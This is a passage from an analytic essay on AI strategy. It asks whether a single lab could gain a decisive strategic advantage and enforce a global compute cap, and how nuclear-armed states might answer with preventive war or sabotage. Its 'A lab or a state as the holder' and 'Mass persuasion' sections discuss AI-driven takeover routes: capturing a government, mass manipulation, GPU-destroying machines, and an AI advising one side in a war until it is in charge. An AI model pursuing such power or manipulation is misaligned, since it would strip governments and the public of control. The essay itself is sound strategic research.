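The political scientist James Fearon doubts that lower costs would be enough. He argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AGI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Both would be extraordinarily complex, and nobody could test them under real conditions. An opponent could also use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

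AI would also help the defender hide. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites false satellite images and underwater drones that imitate submarines as examples. It predicts that decisive leads in this contest will be brief and hard to recognise while they last. A state with such a lead might therefore not recognise it in time to use it.

These replies assume that the defender has time to respond, which it may not. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that governments are very slow to modify strategic defence systems. A thought experiment from OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI makes underwater detection technology advance ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, detection would be fifty years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.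 The example assumes the speed-up and leaves out any matching progress in hiding submarines, but it shows how a fleet that takes decades to build could become outdated. Lalwani agrees that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about deterrence.

Pimpale's own scenario is slower and requires several enormous construction projects, which rivals would see. He suggests that they could respond by building more weapons, interfering with the leader's AI programme or seeking a treaty, although the leader would have little reason to sign one. Building more weapons would stop working if each new silo cost the rival more than it cost the leader to counter. Pimpale has a good case that a large and lasting AI lead would make deterrence more expensive to maintain. But he does not answer Fearon's point about testing, because cheaper hardware would not let a government rehearse an attack that has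 to work completely the first time.

Beliefs about a technology could cause trouble well before it works. A series of RAND workshops, reported by Government Executive (2018), concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might seriously weaken a state's sense of security. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's weapons could undermine deterrence. According to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), an all-out race would come from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation could also lead a rival to consider a preventive attack, even if Fearon is right.

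### How large a lead is

People usually measure an AI lead in months. To turn months into a ratio of capability, suppose that the leader is L months ahead and that some measure of capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

R = 2^(L/d)

| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.4 |
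| 12 months | 8 | 2 |
| 24 months | 64 | 4 |

A doubling time of four months is realistic for at least one measure. The research organisation METR tracks how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. According to measurements from 2026, this length doubles roughly every three to four months.

R compares the capabilities of AI systems, not military power. If one lab's system can complete sixteen-hour tasks and another's can complete two-hour tasks, the first lab is ahead by a factor of eight on this measure, but that does not give its country eight times as many ships or missiles that are eight times as accurate. Factories, weapons stocks and trained crews grow at their own rates. The military value of a lead also depends on whether it crosses a threshold. A small lead that let a state find every enemy submarine would be worth far more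 than a huge lead in writing software. Even a large lead might be worth very little if it let the state find only nine submarines out of ten.

Most of the leads people describe in AI are short. The six-month American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimate would mean a ratio of 2.8 at a four-month doubling time. For competing labs, Yudkowsky guesses that others would catch up in three months to two years, which at the same doubling time gives ratios from 1.7 to 64, too wide a range to support much of a conclusion. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next ones.

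Estimates of a rival's progress can also be badly wrong. The Modern War Institute compares the surprise over low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. The American government confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles from the air, but some senior officials still refused to believe it. No comparable method would show that a rival had built a superintelligent system.

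Openly released models shorten leads further, because followers can build on them directly. Schneider and Mittelsteadt warned in 2023 that open models, espionage and the movement of researchers would erode the American lead in algorithms, and DeepSeek's later success fits that warning. Falling compute requirements also help followers. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured among major developers, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute could match a modest result about fifteen months later.

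### Whether gradual progress could still produce the advantage

If AI improved overnight, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a gradual takeoff of the kind Christiano expects, rivals would stay close behind the leader. But in 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that one project could still gain a decisive advantage in that case.

He began with the Industrial Revolution, when he thought a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should have the same effect. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length. A company might keep one by not sharing its discoveries, since it would only have to keep them secret for a few years, whereas spies and emigrants had decades to carry inventions out of a country during the Industrial Revolution.

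Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 a year. The company is three years ahead. If everyone then starts working ten times faster, the rival discovers 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months.

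The company's own research speeds up as well, so it may add to its stock of secret ideas. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The comparison holds only if each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research that the rival can also use, the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

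The formula for R gives the same result. When progress speeds up tenfold, the doubling time d falls to a tenth. If the lead L stayed the same, R would become enormous. But if the leader keeps only a fixed stock of secret ideas, L also falls to a tenth, and R does not change. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

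Kokotajlo still thinks that having 30 per cent of the strategically important research inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. A reader suggested that spying and leaks depend on people, and so might not speed up as much as technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader keep its secrets, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shrinking leads. His retraction makes a decisive advantage much less likely if research is widely spread, but matters less if one project does a large share of it.

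### A lab or a state as the holder

Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major power could plausibly pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress speeds up. He did not think the same of a company. Part of the reason is that a company that keeps its inventions secret loses the income from selling them, while competitors that do sell can invest more. A government can fund a secret project by taxing a whole growing economy.

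A state also has territory, armed forces and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. A lab's offices and data centres stand on land that a government controls. A lab that designed an excellent interceptor would still need factories to make thousands of them and permission to deploy them, and it could not deter an attack while it was building them. Christiano expects that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to government confiscation than to seize the world's resources without serious consequences.

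At present, a lab could hardly hide a data centre large enough to train a leading model, even though a company is smaller than a country. Bostrom thought that large projects would be easy to monitor, but that a small project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. Pimpale notes that a lab could keep a covert weapon only as long as its government did not know about it. Public capabilities, which let the holder make threats openly, usually belong to states.

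Labs also have trouble keeping their secrets from foreign governments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if stealing his company's models were a state's top priority, "They would succeed" (quoted by Schneider and Mittelsteadt). More recently, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast that security staff at major labs assume China has probably penetrated them already. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, and labs may have improved their defences since Amodei spoke. Governments also fail to keep secrets. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

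Kokotajlo imagines another route for a company, which is to gain control of the American government rather than fight it. The company would use lobbying and activism that AI makes far more effective, and perhaps some underhand methods. By then, its AI systems might control the company. In the discussion of Grace's summary, a participant pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from disease, hostages and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would also find allies, and could advise one side in a war among humans until the AI was in charge.

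The Spanish conquests show that a small group can win without matching its opponent's total resources. They are weaker evidence that an AI lab could do so, because the lab's government knows where it is, can inspect it, and may be using the same AI systems. If a lab did succeed this way, its advantage would come largely from the territory, army and nuclear weapons of the state it had captured.

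## Why a limited rule may need power over every state

A compute cap is a narrow rule. It does not affect taxes, borders or most uses of computers, so a lab might seem to need only a little power to impose one. The argument that it would need a decisive strategic advantage anyway has five premises:

1. A cap works only if it binds every actor able to break it.
2. Some of these actors are states, or companies that states protect, and they will not consent.
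3. A lab acting alone must therefore compel them.
4. Destroying their hardware once is not enough, because they can rebuild it.
5. The strongest unwilling states have nuclear weapons.

If all five are true, the lab needs lasting power over every state, even if all it wants is to limit training runs.

### Whom the cap has to bind

The number of actors who could break a cap depends on how high it is. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 500,000 dollars. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is a realistic rate for training. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹, so the number of chips needed to reach a ceiling of C FLOP in that time is

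n = C / (3.5 × 10²¹)

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 9 million dollars |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 90 million dollars |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 9 billion dollars |

Thousands of companies and universities could afford to break the lowest cap, but only the largest companies and richest states could afford to break the highest. A higher cap leaves the lab with fewer opponents, but it is not much easier to impose by force because those that remain have the most money and the strongest governments behind them.

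According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent is still a million chips if the world has 20 million frontier AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. If these are about as fast as H100s, they could carry out three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, or about 3,500 runs of 10²⁴.

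In a Newsweek opinion piece, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argues that American limits would be "symbolic at best" if China and Europe had different rules or none. This is too strong for a temporary cap, which can delay a dangerous system even if it has gaps. Scher and colleagues expect a joint American and Chinese pause to have this effect. But a cap that has to last for decades must cover every capable developer.

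### Why some states would have to be compelled

Governments have been reluctant to accept binding limits. In February 2026, 88 countries signed the Delhi Declaration, a statement of shared principles for AI. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that twelve countries, including the United States, held out until the organisers added a clause making the declaration voluntary and non-binding. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, argued that a country gains technological sovereignty by owning AI infrastructure, not by limiting it.

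The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar point about an easier case in a reply to Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though people already know what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research. He therefore doubts that frightening demonstrations of AI would lead governments to ban AI.

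But attitudes can change. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. In a poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slow. Both facts make a permanent refusal less certain, though neither shows that a government would accept a cap. The premise about consent is a forecast, and most of the evidence for it comes from a period without an AI disaster.

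If some states refuse, a lab acting alone can either threaten them or sabotage their training hardware. Using threats to make a government change what it is doing, which is called compellence, works only if that government believes the threat and would rather give in than resist. Sabotage doesn't depend on the government's decision, but the lab has to be able to reach the hardware more than once. Either way, the lab also needs protection from its own government, which could act against it before any foreign state did.

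### The rebuilding problem

If a lab destroyed every AI chip and chip factory in the world, engineers would still know how to build them, and governments would have a strong new reason to do so. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* predicted that countries would rebuild the factories and carry on as before, in a more hostile world. Wentworth agreed that the lab would also need some way to stop new chips from being made.

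The delay would also be shorter than the time needed to replace all the chips, because a developer needs only enough for one dangerous run, and that number falls as algorithms improve. Suppose the run takes 100,000 chips today and the first new factory opens after three years. If the number falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the developer would then need only about 3,700. Algorithmic progress would probably slow, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But even if it stopped, the developer would need only 100,000 chips, half a per cent of the 20 million that exist now. A rebuilt industry would produce that many early on, so the delay would last little longer than it takes to open the first new factory.

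The lab would then have to strike again, against governments that knew what to expect and had guarded or hidden their factories. It could avoid this in Bensinger's case, where another project makes humanity safe before the delay runs out. Otherwise, the lab has to keep preventing reconstruction for as long as the danger lasts.

### Nuclear-armed holdouts

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States and China, the two countries leading AI development, are both nuclear powers. According to The Korea Times, they have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. A lab that could compel every country except these two would control at most about a tenth of the compute that the cap is meant to limit.

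A government might not start a nuclear war over one act of sabotage that killed nobody, since it would risk its own destruction. It might be more willing to take that risk over a permanent cap, especially if the enforcer keeps a powerful AI for itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. A confrontation could also escalate by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* warns that major wars could become more likely if armed forces rely on AI for their decisions.

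*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The project must reach superintelligence without being stopped by force or coercion, and the system must be able to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. Fearon doubts AI could meet the second condition. If he is right, then on this argument the lab needs a power it cannot get.

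A participant in the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objects that preventing anyone else's AGI from taking over may be much easier than controlling the world forever. The lab would have less to do, since it would not have to collect taxes or run courts. But it would have to win every serious dispute with any government about training AI. The government could use its army, police and economy in that dispute, so the lab would need enough power to overcome all of them, even if it only ever used that power on this one subject.

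### From one act to governing the world

The commenter who raised the rebuilding problem also argued that, after the act, every government would regard the lab as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. The lab's AI would therefore have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing, the lab would probably also have to become the government, take over existing governments, or persuade them to cooperate.

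The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a "full-on FAI" (friendly AI, an older term for a system so well aligned that people could safely give it full control). This doubt is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's plan, which depends on the AI needing to do only one limited task. An AI that designs microscopic machines might not need to understand people, but one that fights wars and manages governments would. It would also have to stay reliable for years in situations unlike its training, while its opponents tried to deceive it.

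The comparison with full control is fair about the AI's abilities, but it overstates how good the AI's values would have to be. Developers could keep the power to correct the system and divide the work among several AIs, none of which would have to decide what is good for humanity. The developers would then make those decisions, and nobody outside the lab could overrule them. People would have to trust the lab about as much as they would otherwise trust a friendly AI.

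Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than seeking joint action by governments, even after allowing for how others would react. He did not estimate the chance of success for either approach. The commenter thought that convincing governments might be no harder than a unilateral act, once the military and political work after the act was included.

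### What a lab, a state and a coalition would need

A lab, a powerful state and a coalition of states would need very different things to carry out the enforcer's four tasks.

| Task | Lab acting alone | One powerful state | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect violations | Secret access to sites and networks in every country | Inspectors at home, intelligence services abroad | Shared intelligence, chip tracking and inspections in member countries |
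| Stop them | Sabotage or threats in every country, including its own | Police at home, sanctions or force abroad | Police in each member country, sanctions and export controls on outsiders |
| Withstand retaliation | Protection from its own government and all others | Armed forces, a resilient economy and a nuclear deterrent | Enough members that few strong states remain outside |
| Keep this up | Permanent superiority over every state | The same policy after each change of government | Members that stay and agree on each revision |

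Detection is hardest for the lab because nobody is obliged to let it inspect their chips. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, and inspectors at first have continuous physical access to them. The coalition also bans clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the hardware report its computation directly to an international agency. A lab could obtain similar information only by spying on nearly everyone who owns a large number of chips.

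A state can stop violations at home through its own law. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so an American law could cover most of it without force abroad. To cover Chinese data centres, the American government would need an agreement or some form of pressure. A coalition that included both countries would leave about a tenth of capacity outside. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against those who refused. A lab, by contrast, has no lawful way to close a competitor's data centre.

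States, labs and coalitions also face different risks of retaliation. A state can survive sanctions and deter an invasion, while a lab depends on electricity, bank accounts and buildings that its government can take away. A coalition has less to fear from outsiders if most strong states belong to it, but its members can leave or cheat.

Falling compute requirements make the last task harder even for a coalition. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, then three years later the same chips could achieve that result in about ten weeks. The coalition would then need inspectors at many more sites, and a lab would have to extend its sabotage or surveillance to those sites without help from the governments concerned.

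### Mass persuasion, self-maintaining machines and secrecy

Wentworth suggested two ways for a lab to avoid fighting every government. One was AI-driven propaganda that would make people accept what the lab wanted. The other was microscopic machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are very hard to eradicate. He used both to show that there are possible acts other than open war, and did not present either as a good or realistic plan.

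The commenter replied that propaganda on this scale was another way for the lab to become a world government. This is right if the AI manipulates people so effectively that no government can refuse. The lab would then have power over every state without an army, but it would have to keep that power when leaders changed and succeed in countries that censor foreign media. Another commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* found it hard to imagine a media campaign in the United States closing a state-backed project in China. Honest persuasion is different because governments can refuse. If they agree, the lab does not have to compel them, but it is then using conventional policy influence.

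Self-maintaining machines are meant to solve the rebuilding problem, since they would destroy new chips without further action by the lab. The commenter expected people to find chips that did not fit the machines' definition of a GPU. With a broad definition, the machines could also destroy processors that hospitals and power stations need, while a narrow one would be easy to evade. Someone would have to keep revising the definition, which would give them lasting control over the world's computers. Governments would also try to destroy the machines. If the machines could survive every such attempt, they would be an irresistible force, which the lab was not supposed to need.

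Secrecy could, at least at first, reduce the need to withstand retaliation, because a government that blames faulty equipment for its failed training runs has nobody to retaliate against. But the lab could not announce a rule or deter anyone from breaking it, and repeated failures would lead to investigations. The sabotage would also have to reach every project. The second commenter compared such sabotage with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet probably took two states to build, was aimed at one known type of equipment, and by his estimate destroyed perhaps 10 per cent of the centrifuges.

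Secrecy therefore reduces the power a lab needs for a first attack, but not the power it needs to keep a cap in place. Using mass manipulation or self-maintaining machines mostly obscures how much power is required, because both still depend on no state being able to resist the lab.

### Payment, defence and help from a government

A lab whose AI made it extremely rich could also try to buy compliance, by paying companies to stay below the cap and offering governments medicines or cheap services. This would reduce the power it needed, because those who accepted would have consented. But it would be expensive, because the lab would have to offer the companies more than they expected to gain from their investments. According to Expreso, Kratsios said that the four largest American companies planned to invest close to 700 billion dollars in AI infrastructure in 2026.

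Governments may ask for more than money. A state that believes its security depends on AI has little reason to accept payment for giving up the ability to develop it, particularly from a lab that keeps that ability. Other states might threaten to build large models so that they are paid to stop. The lab would have to keep paying, check that recipients complied and find another way to deal with states that refused. Payment can reduce the number of holdouts, but it is least likely to work on the nuclear powers.

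Defence, the alternative Shulman favours, is more fundamental because it does not need a cap. According to *Success without dignity*, aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be cheap and easy, or it could plausibly be extremely hard. If it is cheap and easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones, which would put people in a good position to manage what comes next.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is much less hopeful. He argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack may be easier than defence, people might not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and resources would be limited. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems. The remaining options he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing all AGI, relying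 on friendly systems that people cannot correct, or building an enormous defence system.

Defence requires less power if each country can protect itself, for example by securing its own networks and monitoring its own laboratories for biological weapons. This is no longer true if the lab has to enter other countries' data centres to stop a dangerous system. It would then need either their governments' consent or the power to compel them, as with the cap.

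Help from one government would change the lab's position most, by giving it police protection, armed forces and possibly a nuclear deterrent. An American government could also impose the cap by law on most of the world's AI chips. The lab itself would then need much less power, but its government would face a similar problem abroad, because the rule would still have to bind China. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a superpower to threaten sabotage if a rival is turning an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

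*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that a small number of AGI owners with similar values could perform a pivotal act together, and mentions worldwide surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people who direct them. If the owners included all the major nuclear powers, none of these powers would have to overpower another, so far less force would be needed. This reduction depends on dropping the assumption that one lab acts alone, and it still leaves weaker countries subject to a rule they may not have accepted.

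Critch would separate the means of enforcement further from the lab. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he agrees that humanity should have some way to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI developers to plan or build it. His proposal would still require force against a state that refuses to shut down a dangerous system, but the decision to use it would rest with institutions that have a better claim to make it than AI developers do.

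### The limits of time and materials

All these plans assume that a powerful AI can quickly turn good ideas into working equipment. The commenter who mentioned Stuxnet objected that the AI would still need parts, factories and tests. In the engineering projects he had worked on, thinking of a solution had taken less than 1 per cent of the effort, and the rest had gone into building it, finding out why it failed and trying again.

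A standard formula shows why this matters. If a fraction f of a project's time is work that an AI can do s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even with unlimited s, S cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f). The project can become at most about 1 per cent faster if f is 1 per cent, twice as fast if f is 50 per cent, and ten times as fast if f is 90 per cent. The commenter's figure is probably too low for this purpose, because he counted only the original idea. Finding faults and redesigning parts also involve a lot of thinking that an AI could speed up, although waiting for a delivery does not.

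He estimated that standard electronic components normally take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and that some took more than a year during the chip shortage. If a new machine needed ten rounds of redesign, each with new parts, the deliveries alone would take two to three years. An AI could reduce the number of rounds through better simulation, or order parts for several designs at once. It would still have to test the machine in real conditions, and human workers would still make mistakes assembling it. If rivals catch up as quickly as Yudkowsky expects, the lab could run out of time before its equipment was ready.

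The commenter also doubted that an AI could simply take over an existing factory. Even highly automated factories make particular products, and people have to supply materials, adjust the machines and finish the work. The lab would need new buildings, suppliers and probably billions of dollars, and its competitors and government would notice.

He claimed only that a superintelligent system would need a period of construction before it could take over the world. The length of that period depends on the method. A cyberattack requires little new hardware. A state could give a project priority over other customers and hide it at a military site. A lab that needed physical machines in every country would have to build them while its own government could still shut it down.

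## Why states would treat such a lab as a threat to their existence

A government that discovered such a project would have reason to stop it, even if it supported a compute cap. A lab that can impose a cap on unwilling states can also impose a tax, a border or a new leader. Only the lab's own decision would limit it to the cap, and no government could hold it to that decision afterwards.

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in its territory. Companies may employ armed guards, but only on terms that the state sets and can enforce. If a lab could overrule its government about data centres, the police and the courts would keep their authority over other matters only because the lab let them. Foreign governments would depend on the lab in the same way, and its staff and owners would also be outside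 their jurisdiction.

Governments would also have to worry about the lab failing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a rival's very powerful AI as a threat to other states' survival whether the rival loses control of it and endangers everyone, or keeps control and can dominate everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an AI race in which the follower suffers the full harm if the leader fails at alignment. Proof that the lab's AI was well aligned with its developers would not reassure other governments much, because alignment would reduce the danger of an accident but make domination more feasible.

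### The commitment problem

The lab could sincerely promise to use its power only for the cap, but research on the causes of war explains why that may not be enough. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some settlement to war, but one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody can make it comply.

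A commitment problem can lead to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects its opponent to be much stronger later. The rising side would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its strength, and the declining side would like to accept. But both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side was dominant, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

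This can happen without greed or misunderstanding. In Fearon's model, both sides know each other's motives and agree about who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. He thinks a Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Similarly, a government could believe that a lab did not want to rule the world and still fear having to accept whatever the lab later asked for.

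The cap would also weaken the states that accepted it. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A state that gave up large training runs would lose its best means of catching up with the lab, so it would find the next demand harder to refuse. But *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that such concessions are likely to cause war only if they produce a large jump in relative power. A cap that exempted the lab could produce such a jump. One that also bound the lab would change the balance less, although the lab would keep the AI it had used to impose the cap.

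### When a state would attack

A simplified version of Powell's model gives the condition for an attack. Suppose everything the state and the lab could disagree about is worth 1 in total, and the winner of a fight gets all of it. The state's chance of winning is s₁ now and s₂ once the lab's AI is ready. If they fight, the state loses c and the lab loses k, whoever wins.

If the state fights now, it can expect s₁ − c. If it waits, the lab could later fight and expect (1 − s₂) − k. The lab would not accept a settlement worth less than that, so the most it would leave to the state is s₂ + k. The state therefore does better by attacking now if s₁ − c is greater than s₂ + k, which is the same as

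s₁ − s₂ > c + k

A state attacks now if its chance of winning will fall by more than the total losses both sides would suffer from fighting.

Suppose the state's chance of winning a fight with the lab is 0.6 now and 0.05 later, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.5 to the state. If the state waits, the lab could expect 0.85 from a fight, so it would concede at most 0.15. The state therefore attacks now, because waiting would lower its chance of winning by 0.55, which is more than the 0.2 the two sides together would lose by fighting.

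Both sides would have preferred a deal. An equal split would give each of them 0.5, which is as much as the state could expect from a war now and more than the 0.3 the lab could expect. But once its AI was ready, the lab could get 0.85 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep to the split. It could try to compensate the state in advance by giving it everything until that point. With these figures, that would be enough only if the waiting period accounted for at least 41 per cent of the value of the whole future, which is implausible if the AI is two years away.

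Powell's own version assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the prize, whoever wins. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. With d at 0.2, it attacks if its chance of winning would fall by more than 0.25.

Changing the figures in the simple model shows which states have most reason to act. All of the numbers are invented.

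| Situation | State's chance now | State's chance later | Total cost of fighting | Attack now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state in the example | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Same state, expecting a much more destructive war | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.8 | No |
| Same state, if the lab's AI gives it only a modest advantage | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 | No |
| Lab's own government, using the police | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |

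The lab's own government has the strongest reason to act, because it can use legal powers and police to close the lab with very little difficulty. A foreign state might hold back if it expected an attack to lead to nuclear war. The lab could also avoid an attack by leaving the foreign state at least a 40% chance of winning, but that state could then refuse the cap with a fair prospect of success.

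### What the model leaves out

In the model, the shift in power simply happens, but a lab chooses to build its AI. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes research in which he and Alexandre Debs argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which the other side may be able to deter. If everyone could see the investment, the state considering it would expect an attack and not go ahead, so there would be no war. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the rising side is doing. The condition above shows when a state has a motive to attack, but a lab that understood this might stop before the state had to attack.

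The model also assumes the state and the lab are competing for a fixed prize. If dangerous AI from other developers could kill everyone, the state would also benefit from the lab's success. Suppose stopping the lab leaves a chance r of a catastrophe that destroys everything the state has won, and the lab would have removed this risk. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − r) − 0.1 to the state, and waiting, which is worth 0.15, is better only if r is more than about 58 per cent. Few governments believe the risk is that high, and one that did could still prefer to take over the lab's project or negotiate a ban.

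An attack might not stop the lab permanently either, because its researchers could rebuild, and this makes attacking now less worthwhile. If several states feel threatened, each might also wait for another to attack and face the consequences.

The two sides would also disagree about their chances of winning. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Japan could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts a similar problem with AI. Satellites can help a rival estimate a data centre's capacity, but it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms are running there or how capable the resulting systems are, especially if developers keep their best models to themselves.

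The historical record only partly supports the model. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks preventive motives usually combine with other causes to make war more likely. Even in July 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

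War between nuclear powers might harm any state more than it could gain, so a threatened state would look for a less harmful option. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is the obvious choice. They call the resulting situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

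They describe the possible responses as a ladder of escalation, starting with spying and moving to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

*Superintelligence Strategy* regards Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the default because an AI project is much easier to damage than to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. In the simple model, sabotage lets the state act while suffering a small fraction of the harm a war would bring, so a state that would never start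 a nuclear war over an AI project might still sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about states, but a lab planning a pivotal act would be seeking what they call a strategic monopoly, which is something close to a decisive strategic advantage. They criticise proposals for an American government project with this aim because satellites could easily observe the site and China would not wait for the United States to finish. A private lab would have even less protection.

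States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These cases show that governments will attack a project they fear, but none involved a rival of equal strength in peacetime, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not do so.

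"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is unlikely to remain stable without effort. It recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Even with these measures, it presents the standoff as a way to gain time that is unlikely to last for decades.

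### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

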